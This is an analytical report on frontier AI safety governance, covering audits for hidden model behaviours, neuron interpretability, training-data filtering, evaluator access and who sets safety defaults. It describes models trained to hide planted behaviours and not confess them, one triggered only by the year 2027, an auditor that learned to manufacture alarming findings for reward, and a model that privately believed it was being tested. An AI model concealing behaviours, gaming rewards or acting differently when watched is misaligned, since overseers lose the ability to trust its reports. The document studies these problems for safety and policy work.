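*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models trained not to confess their planted behaviours. The behaviours were of 14 kinds, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per investigation. Shone and Dunlap later used a stronger auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, to audit 68 small modifications to models, 58 with hidden behaviours and 10 clean.

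| Audit | Auditor's tools | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| | Chat, plus pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| | Chat, plus a second model that writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Shone and Dunlap | Outputs only | 40% |
| | Also pushing the model along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
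| | Also neuron readings | 75% |

In AuditBench, the best tools worked only by varying the prompts, and feature dictionaries helped little. The tool with the 58% average found over 80% of planted behaviours that models had learned from documents describing them, but it had little advantage on models that had learned from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing. A detection rate from easy cases could therefore be much too high for a real model.

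Neuron readings did better in the later audit, partly because they could reveal behaviour that never appeared in the outputs. One model would bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027, and no prompt mentioned that year. The auditor with neuron readings identified the behaviour in all three attempts.

But the researchers could compare each fine-tuned model with the version before fine-tuning. A developer looking for dangerous knowledge that a model picked up during its original training has no such earlier version. Finding an odd behaviour also doesn't show that the same tools would find a missing or hidden skill.

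Even if the 75% rate did apply to capabilities, a negative audit would lower a 10% starting probability only to about 2.7%, which is still above the 2% break-even point in the earlier example. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Even if audits of ten clean models produced no false alarms, the 95% upper limit on that rate would be about 26%.

False alarms are a practical problem for AI auditors. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) rewarded an auditor for alarming findings, and it learned to manufacture them. To keep false alarms rare, the researchers had to include models without planted behaviours in its training.

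### The argument over neurons

A developer could defend a claim of absence more easily if it could read everything in the model. Researchers had largely given up on reading models neuron by neuron, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread the evidence.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately and calls them poles. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of one open model, Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on choices such as how many weak activations to count. They are still a large change from 2023, when a project Cammarata started at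 OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supported part of this by examining both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron responds to both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

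Two other papers support the same conclusion. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations built from neurons can be as compact as those built from learned features. It also found that adjusting the neurons that link a city to its state could change a model's answer. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as predictable and easy to describe concisely.

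The main dispute is about scale. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000, so an auditor has much more to examine. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% estimate. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' private models, but expects that some of the methods would.

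If Cammarata is right, auditors will find it easier to show that a model has certain knowledge. Showing that it lacks certain knowledge would still be hard, because they can't read every neuron. Suppose a model has 460,000 neurons with two poles each, and 3% of the poles, or about 28,000, are unreadable. According to 新智元, the Anthropic researchers usually had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons to make a model lose a fact. Even if each fact took 273 poles and no two facts shared any, the unreadable poles could hold about 100 facts.

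Neurons are also only part of a model, and in the experiment with harmful intent, the wrong answers arose largely in attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. And a dangerous capability may consist of ordinary knowledge that the model combines well, in which case there would be no dangerous fact to find.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, that neither internal nor behavioural methods were likely to become reliable enough to rule out deception. He recommended using interpretability as one layer of defence among several. The neuron results weaken one reason for his pessimism, the difficulty of separating mixed concepts, but they don't make it possible to prove that a search has missed nothing. I think his conclusion still holds for claims that something is absent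 from a model.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can avoid searching a model for dangerous knowledge by removing the source of that knowledge from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models had the same design and were trained on the same amount of text, but some were trained without documents that a filter linked to biological threats.

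The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training set. The stricter version removed all of them. In the other version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models did poorly on biology questions used as a safe substitute for testing dangerous knowledge. They also resisted learning that knowledge through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Attackers usually need only a few hundred steps to undo safeguards that developers add after training. The slow relearning is good evidence that the knowledge was mostly absent, since hidden knowledge should have returned quickly.

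The test still used few resources compared with those of a professional team. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that much fine-tuning takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly nine hours on one H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed. An adversary with $1 million could do far more fine-tuning if it could find enough suitable text.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use the information missing from their training data when it was supplied in the prompt, as a search tool could do. None of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such retrieval. Filtering can therefore support the claim that a model lacks certain knowledge, but it doesn't show that a person using the model and a search engine couldn't do the dangerous task.

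The Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering on a much more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that removing material on cyberattacks from the training data cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%, so filtering undid only about a sixth of the improvement. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried twice with the filtered model would succeed 96% of the time, more often than one who tried once with the unfiltered model.

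The drop may be worthwhile, but it doesn't justify presuming that the model lacks the capability, because a model that succeeds on 81% of the tasks has demonstrated it. Even a much larger drop would show only that the model performs worse without help, unless the score stayed low after fine-tuning and with search tools.

Filtering training data probably works better for specialised biology than for hacking because the biology questions depend on particular facts. Hacking relies heavily on programming and reasoning, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model for ordinary work.

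A different approach would keep the knowledge but confine it to a part of the model that the developer can disable. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes research with AE Studio on this, aimed at letting trusted users keep access. A developer relying on such a switch would have to test the model with that part disabled and check that fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge.

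### Conditions for admitting the evidence

A developer should have to meet five conditions before using evidence from inside a model or from its training data to override a default. The table shows how they apply to low test scores after unlearning and to the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*.

| Condition | What the developer must show | Low scores after unlearning | Filtered models |
|---|---|---|---|
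| Validation on planted cases | The method finds known examples in a blind test that includes clean models | Not met; scores missed knowledge in most of 23 models | Partly met; unfiltered models provide a comparison, but the test was not blind |
| Causal confirmation | Changing the supposed cause changes the result, and a random change does not | Not met; small changes can bring answers back | Largely met; the researchers varied the training data and kept the design the same |
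| Coverage | The evidence accounts for all parts of the model, relevant languages and outside sources of information | Not met | Not met; the models can use information from a prompt |
| Independent replication | An outside team gets the same result | Outsiders have repeatedly recovered knowledge | Possible, because the models and data are public |
| Survival under fine-tuning | The model relearns no faster than one that never had the knowledge | Not met; accuracy recovered to 88% of its original level | Met up to 300 million tokens, but not with retrieval added |

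The neuron audit only partly meets the first condition, because its detection rate is too low for the earlier example and ten clean models are too few. It also covers behaviours learned in fine-tuning rather than capabilities learned in the original training. Kimi K3.1 Pro still does the tasks, so it fails before any of these conditions apply.

Coverage will probably be the hardest condition to meet, and it would be impossible to meet if it required a complete account of every neuron. A developer should instead state how much of the model it could not read, and test whether auditors can find planted knowledge of that size. If auditors can find 50 planted facts but not five, the developer can claim only that the model has no large body of hidden knowledge on the subject.

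As with elicitation, the fine-tuning budget should match the assumed adversary's. Testers should also train the model on only half of the relevant facts and test it on the rest, as Deeb and Roger did. If the model recalls facts that weren't in this training, it must already have contained them.

No published evidence about a frontier model appears to meet all five conditions. For now, internal evidence is most useful as a second test alongside behavioural tests. Evidence of data filtering can lower the starting probability that a model has a fact-heavy capability, though assessors should still presume that a user with a search tool can supply the missing facts.

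### Evidence that strengthens a default

Internal evidence can also give assessors a reason to be more cautious. If a model scores 25% on dangerous questions but assigns the highest probability to the right answers, assessors should keep presuming that it has the knowledge, and probably consider this more likely than before. Internal methods may also reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose, but assessors can't yet rely on them for this.

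*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method in which one model describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed that it was in a test but didn't say so. Good behaviour in those tests is weaker evidence of the model's disposition and of how it would behave in real use.

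Reconstruction can be accurate even when the description is partly wrong, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Assessors should require similar checks, and a control such as a random network or a clean model, before they tighten a default. One confirmed example is enough to show that knowledge is present, so they don't need full coverage.

### Who could check the evidence

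An outside team can't repeat most of this work through an ordinary chat window. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators and matches each to a standard that the EU's Code of Practice mentions when it calls for "appropriate" access. The last column of the table below applies these levels to the evidence discussed here.

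| Level | What evaluators get | Standard in the Code | What they could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and outputs, with minimal information | Best practice | Whether new questions or prompts recover the knowledge |
| AL2 | Some internals, such as the probabilities of possible answers, with substantial information | State of the art | Whether the right answer still ranks first |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients and fine-tuning, with comprehensive information | More innovative | Whether interventions or fine-tuning restore the ability, and what the training filter removed |

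AL2 would be enough to repeat the comparison that exposed 14 of the 23 unlearned models, but most of the five conditions require AL3. If Charnock and colleagues have matched the levels correctly, a developer could meet the Code's best-practice standard while giving outsiders no way to check its internal evidence.

Time is also a constraint. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is very little time to design interventions, fine-tune a model and investigate the failures, even for assessors working inside the company.

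Deeper access carries risks. Evaluators who can fine-tune a model may learn how to bypass its safeguards, and detailed output probabilities can reveal its size and design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks, for example by letting evaluators run approved analyses through a controlled interface without copying the weights.

A developer that relies on internal evidence to set aside a default should therefore have to give at least one independent team AL3 access and enough time to repeat the main result. If the developer considers giving that access too risky, it can keep the evidence private and leave the default in place.

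## Who should write the rules and revise them

At present, a developer that submits evidence against a default usually also decides whether that evidence is good enough. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI also wrote the thresholds. One organisation therefore does four jobs that could go to different bodies: writing the default, applying it, judging rebuttals, and deciding how much risk to accept.

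### Four jobs and what each one needs

The jobs are easiest to tell apart in the earlier example, where a model scores 50 on a test with a threshold of 70.

| Job | In the example | What the job needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what risk to accept | Safeguards are worth their cost if the chance that the model has the capability is above 2% | Legitimacy, because other people bear the risk |
| Writing the default | Better elicitation has added more than 25 points in only 2% of past cases, so assessors add 25 | Expertise, and speed in revising the figure |
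| Applying the default | The score counts as 75, which is over the threshold | Access to the model |
| Judging a rebuttal | An outside team gained only 3 points after serious effort, and somebody decides whether 3 can replace 25 | Independence, expertise and access |

If one body does all four tasks, outsiders may be unable to tell why a rule changed. For example, a company that cuts its margin from 25 points to 10 may have learned that elicitation adds less than it thought, or it may have switched from the 98th percentile to the median and accepted far more risk. If a public body has fixed the percentile and a technical body publishes the data, anyone can see whether the percentile or the data changed.

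*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that a government accountable to Parliament, rather than companies, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept, with researchers advising it. The committee lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, and the first is that nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds.

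There is also a precedent for having one body write the defaults and others use them. In 1983, the Red Book committee recommended that Congress create a Board on Risk Assessment Methods, a scientific body that would draft inference guidelines for the agencies and periodically revise them, but Congress never created it.

Excluding developers from the rule-making process entirely would waste knowledge, since the people who run the tests often know best where the tests go wrong. Developers should be able to propose a change to any default, as long as somebody else decides whether to adopt it.

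### What the candidate authors have done

Developers have the most access and can change a rule within weeks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twenty companies had agreed to publish safety policies and twelve had done so by December 2025. METR found that the policies commonly include an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities and a plan for updating the policy. But companies with the same intention can still use different margins, and a company can loosen its own rule as quickly as tighten it.

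The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers fund, could help bring the companies' practices closer together. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes emerging practice across the field and calls itself a snapshot. Common practice is a weak basis for a default, because every company might be testing too little. The forum would be more useful for pooling data. If five companies each compared early and later scores on five capabilities in two models, they would have the 50 comparisons needed for a rough estimate of the 98th percentile. The forum could publish the spread of results without naming the companies.

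Standards bodies are slower. ISO normally reviews each standard every five years, which may be often enough for definitions and reporting formats but is far too slow for a token budget. ISO 42001, which OpenAI lists among the influences on its governance framework, covers how an organisation should manage AI risks but doesn't specify what to assume about a capability that nobody managed to test.

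Technical institutes are better placed to set the numbers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has produced much of the public evidence on elicitation, and in October 2026 its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* set out the practices it considers most urgent. AISI wants to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, and said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. That approach would suit writing a default, since AISI could publish a margin and leave a regulator to make it binding.

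AISI is less well placed to judge rebuttals, because it cannot compel companies to share their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that in September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. A similar hold could use up all the time available for testing a model, since AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The MPs' committee adds that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

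AISI also belongs to NAAIMES, an international network of public institutes whose ten members include the US, Japan and the EU. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guidance document in July. The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) leaves out red-team testing, evaluations of AI agents and expert assessment of capabilities, though it says that many of its practices also apply to agents. Assessors particularly need agreed assumptions on these subjects.

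The EU has gone furthest in dividing the work. Legislators put the presumption about training computation into the AI Act and let the Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code of Practice with input from more than 1,000 participants, and the Commission and the AI Board then accepted it. The drafting took less than a year, which was quick for such a detailed text, but it left the size of the safety margin undecided. The AI Office, unlike AISI, can require access to a model.

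Independent scientific panels have mostly summarised evidence for governments. The EU panel can also alert the Commission, which is closer to challenging a default than to writing one. Panels would judge well whether data support a proposed margin, but their members usually have other jobs and no special access to models.

The ratings below are rough judgements based on this record.

| Author | Expertise | Access to models | Independence | Legitimacy | Time to change a rule |
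|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | High | Full | Low | Low | Weeks |
| Frontier Model Forum | High | Through its members | Low | Low | Months |
| Standards bodies | Mixed | Little | Medium, since company staff often take part | Medium | Years |
| Technical institutes | High | Depends on goodwill | Fairly high | Medium | Months |
| EU AI Office | Medium | Backed by law | High | High | Months for guidance |
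| Legislatures | Low | Only what they legislate for | Medium, given lobbying | Highest | Years |
| Scientific panels | High | Little | High, if members disclose their interests | Medium | Months to a year |

No candidate is strong on every criterion. A legislature has the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, but it should not choose the number of tokens in a test. A technical institute could set that number, with a scientific panel checking its reasoning.

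### The US commitments

The United States has no general law on frontier AI safety, but Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes the accord's four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

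The accord originally contained no dates, but the companies agreed to deadlines in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. No date is set for the auditors to finish.

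The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before the standards have to exist. Auditors need a standard to compare a company's conduct with, and here the company will write its own. Suppose that standard requires cyber tests with 2.5 million tokens. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance even if attackers can afford 50 million.

The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. The gap is real even though Desai, who runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, has a commercial interest in stricter qualifications.

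The government also has a less formal way of controlling releases. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which agencies could see leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, reported in July that officials were negotiating release standards with companies. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the government is, in practice, licensing models.

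When a test is unclear, a licensing authority has to presume either that the model is dangerous and hold it back, or that it is safe and allow its release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell which presumption officials use or what evidence would change their minds, so developers can't rebut the presumption.

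None of the accord's published commitments specifies what to assume when evidence is missing. The January standards could, if the companies included their margins, token budgets and assumed adversaries, and the evidence that would justify changing each one. The six companies could then compare their assumptions for the first time, even if they didn't agree on them.

### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is binding law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains how it works and what the state still has to decide. Under the law, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies have powers to check what they disclose. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

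The Carnegie report is a guide to implementing SB 53 and does not measure the law's effects. It describes a dilemma in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave the public exposed, and it presents SB 53 as a way to generate the missing evidence. It argues that California must still decide which companies to cover, how detailed their safety frameworks must be, and how to sort incident reports. It also calls for a stronger evaluation sector and preparations for AI that automates AI research.

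SB 53 lets each company choose its own assumptions, so it is closer to Barnett and Thiergart's "declare and justify" proposal than to a default. Unlike that proposal, it does not include the power to stop development when a justification fails. Whether the public sees the assumptions depends on how much detail the state demands. California could ask every company to list, in the same format, what it assumes about elicitation, attackers and untested capabilities. After a year or two, a technical body could use these lists as a good basis for writing common defaults and would know which companies were outliers.

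### What happens to outside findings

Outside assessors can do little good as judges if developers are free to ignore them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) looked for public evidence of how developers respond to outside evaluations. It collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models from these reports and classified 211 as adverse findings that might be safety hazards under the developers' own policies.

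Of the 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response, defined as a model change, new safeguard or access restriction that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% may include warnings that companies acted on, either by fixing the problem quietly or by announcing the fix without crediting anyone. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, about 43% of the significant findings would remain unaddressed. But a regulator can't rely on an undocumented fix. The researchers compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

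A default could supply part of this procedure. If an outside team demonstrates a capability that a company has ruled out, the model would immediately be presumed to have it again, and the company would have to answer the finding publicly to remove that presumption. If the company didn't respond, the safeguards would stay in place. At present, a company can usually ignore such a finding without consequence.

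Outsiders also need to see more than a finished model. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents. It addresses seven design questions: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising serious concerns. These proposals have little evidence from practice behind them, because developers have little experience with such arrangements. Stephen Casper is an author of both this paper and the Belfer study, so the two are not independent support for stronger outside scrutiny.

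GovAI would have embedded evaluators start with model alignment and with how developers monitor and control the AI agents they use internally. Elicitation would be a sensible addition, because an embedded evaluator could see whether the team stopped trying to raise a score once it neared a threshold, or dropped a test that had produced an awkward result. A visiting evaluator sees the results the company chooses to present. Embedded evaluators may grow close to the people they work with, which is a reason to rotate them.

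Access won't help if assessors examine the wrong things. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), an essay from the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system could miss the main mechanisms of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. A developer could similarly hire an excellent auditor to examine only its biology tests and advertise the result as a clean audit. Somebody other than the auditor's client therefore has to set the scope, including the list of capabilities assumed present until testers rule them out.

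### Conflicts of interest

Developers have the clearest conflict of interest, because a lenient default saves them money. Anthropic acknowledged the problem when it said it wanted third-party judges, though its own executives still decide. In fairness, no established body is ready to take over, but this also lets the company express the wish without giving anything up. It could make the commitment firmer by stating what kind of body it would accept, what access it would provide and whether it would follow a ruling against it.

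OpenAI's safety-case guidelines of September 2026 raise a similar problem. They cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI acknowledges that full safety cases are harder to write rigorously for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges unpredictably at each level of capability. It is working on a framework to codify its practices. A regulator would want to use the company's experience, but if the framework became the industry standard, OpenAI would be writing the rules for judging its own submissions. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can test models before deployment and support independent assessments. Such institutions could take over the job of judging companies' submissions.

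Auditors depend on the companies that hire them. If each auditor has a 20% chance of accepting a weak rebuttal, a developer that can approach five auditors with independent judgements has a 67% chance of finding at least one who accepts it. A public body could prevent this by assigning the auditor and paying the fee from a levy on all developers. Failing that, a developer should have to disclose every auditor it consulted.

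People who favour strict rules can have conflicts of interest too. Safety organisations may find it easier to raise money when the risks look serious, and assurance firms gain customers when audits are compulsory. Regulators get blamed for disasters but rarely for useful products that never reach the market. Large developers may accept an expensive rule because smaller competitors can't afford it. Governments want their own companies to lead and their own agencies to see new models first, as the White House's request about AISI suggests.

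Excluding everyone with an interest would leave few competent judges. The Carnegie report discloses that since the work was done, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another a California state office, and one of its advisers OpenAI. This shows how easily experts move between companies, government and research, though it is no reason to dismiss the report. A reasonable rule would bar anyone with a current financial interest from judging a rebuttal, impose a waiting period after leaving a developer, and require older connections to be published.

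### Hard and soft defaults

Whoever writes a default must also decide how easily evidence can displace it. Risk analysts disagree about whether defaults should be hard, like the firm policy rules that Wilson favoured for repeated yes-or-no decisions, or soft, like the best guesses that scientists agree on and revise case by case. Wilson thought both sides were partly right, and proposed keeping the term "default option" for hard defaults and calling soft ones "inference options".

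Wilson traces hard defaults to delegation. Senior officials can't make every decision themselves, and the experts who decide for them may unknowingly make choices the officials would not have made. A hard default limits the experts' discretion. Anyone who wants to depart from it needs strong evidence and also has to show that the alternative still serves the policy's purpose. The relationship between the public and a developer that assesses its own model is similar, except that the developer also profits from the decision.

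In Wilson's account, an analyst should treat a soft default as the starting estimate in a Bayesian calculation. Suppose better elicitation added an average of 10 points to past models, with a standard deviation of 6, and an outside team estimates a gain of 2 points for a new model, with a standard error of 3. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives a combined estimate of 3.6 points. Under a hard default, the stated margin would instead apply until the developer met the rebuttal standard.

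The difference grows when evidence goes out of date within months. If the past models are a year old, the analyst should trust them less, for instance by doubling their standard deviation to 12. The combined estimate then falls to 2.5 points, close to the figure in the developer's submission. A soft default therefore has the least influence when the field is moving fastest and outsiders have had the least time to check the new evidence.

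A hard default doesn't have that weakness, but its number may be badly out of date. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration took three years to write its cancer guidelines, which is long enough for several generations of AI models. If a legislature set a token budget through the same kind of process, the attackers it was designed for might have changed by the time it was finished.

AI regulators could fix the burden of proof in law and let technical experts set the size of the margin. The law would require that the developer provide the evidence, that safeguards stay in place until someone independent accepts it, and that the margin cover 98% of past cases. The experts would calculate the margin by consensus and recalculate it as new data came in. If the 98th percentile fell from 25 points to 15, they could lower the margin without asking the legislature, because the 98% requirement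 would be unchanged. Moving to the 90th percentile would require a new political decision.

Critics of hard defaults could object that even a fixed burden of proof can entrench a mistake, particularly if the law covers a capability that turns out to be harmless. That is a good reason to let the technical body remove capabilities from the list. Wilson also thought that the people a default affects should help write it, but observed that they don't always do so. For frontier AI, those affected would include hospitals, software maintainers and biology researchers as well as the AI companies.

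### How to revise a default

Several revision procedures already exist, though mostly for company reports and policies. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reconsiders its reports on its most capable models at least every six months and assesses its Frontier Governance Framework at least once a year. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

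| Procedure | Existing example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry or review date | OpenAI's six-monthly and yearly reviews | What applies if the review is late |
| Trigger | OpenAI's revisions after new training or integrations | Who decides that the trigger has occurred |
| Published reasons | Anthropic's public log of policy changes | Why assessors departed from a rule in a particular case |
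| Appeal | A developer's right to ask the European Commission to reconsider a designation after six months | How outsiders can challenge a decision that favours a developer |

A yearly review is too slow for numbers about elicitation. Between July and November 2026, Anthropic assessed four models against its higher weapons threshold, and a margin set before the first assessment might have been wrong by the last. A review every six months would suit these numbers better, and much of it could be routine recalculation from pooled data.

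The effect of an expiry date depends on which rule applies after it. If a 25-point margin fell to zero whenever a review ran late, developers would gain from delaying the review. The old margin should therefore stay in force until the review is finished. It could rise slightly each month until then, to give developers a reason to supply their data on time, but a large rise would penalise them for a regulator's slowness.

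Triggers allow experts to revise a rule before its next review. For example, a margin set at the 98th percentile should be too small in about one of 50 comparisons. If it is too small in at least four of 50 independent comparisons, the experts should raise it immediately, because a correct margin would be too small that often only about 2% of the time. Other triggers could include a new elicitation method that works across many models, or a sharp fall in the price of computation. A technical body should declare that a trigger has occurred, because a developer has an incentive to overlook it.

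Whenever a judge accepts a rebuttal, it should publish its reasons and the evidence it relied on, leaving out details that would help attackers. The next developer would then know what standard to meet, as chemical companies did after the EPA published its criteria for kidney tumours in male rats. The decisions would also help show whether the default is too strict. If judges accepted nine out of ten rebuttals, either the default would be too strict or the judges too lenient, and the people who write the rules should find out which.

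Developers and outside researchers should both be able to appeal, because a developer will challenge a decision that leaves costly safeguards in place but has no reason to challenge one that wrongly removes them. An outside researcher should first have to reproduce the capability within the stated budget or identify a serious doubt that the decision didn't address. This requirement would keep out general complaints about AI. A different panel should hear the appeal within perhaps 30 days, and any safeguards should stay in place until it rules.

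Publishing weights needs a stricter timetable because nobody can recall them afterwards. The MPs' committee lists insufficient safeguards for irreversible release as one of the ten gaps it identifies. A developer that wins a rebuttal should be able to loosen the safeguards on its own service straight away, but should wait for the appeal period to end before publishing the weights.
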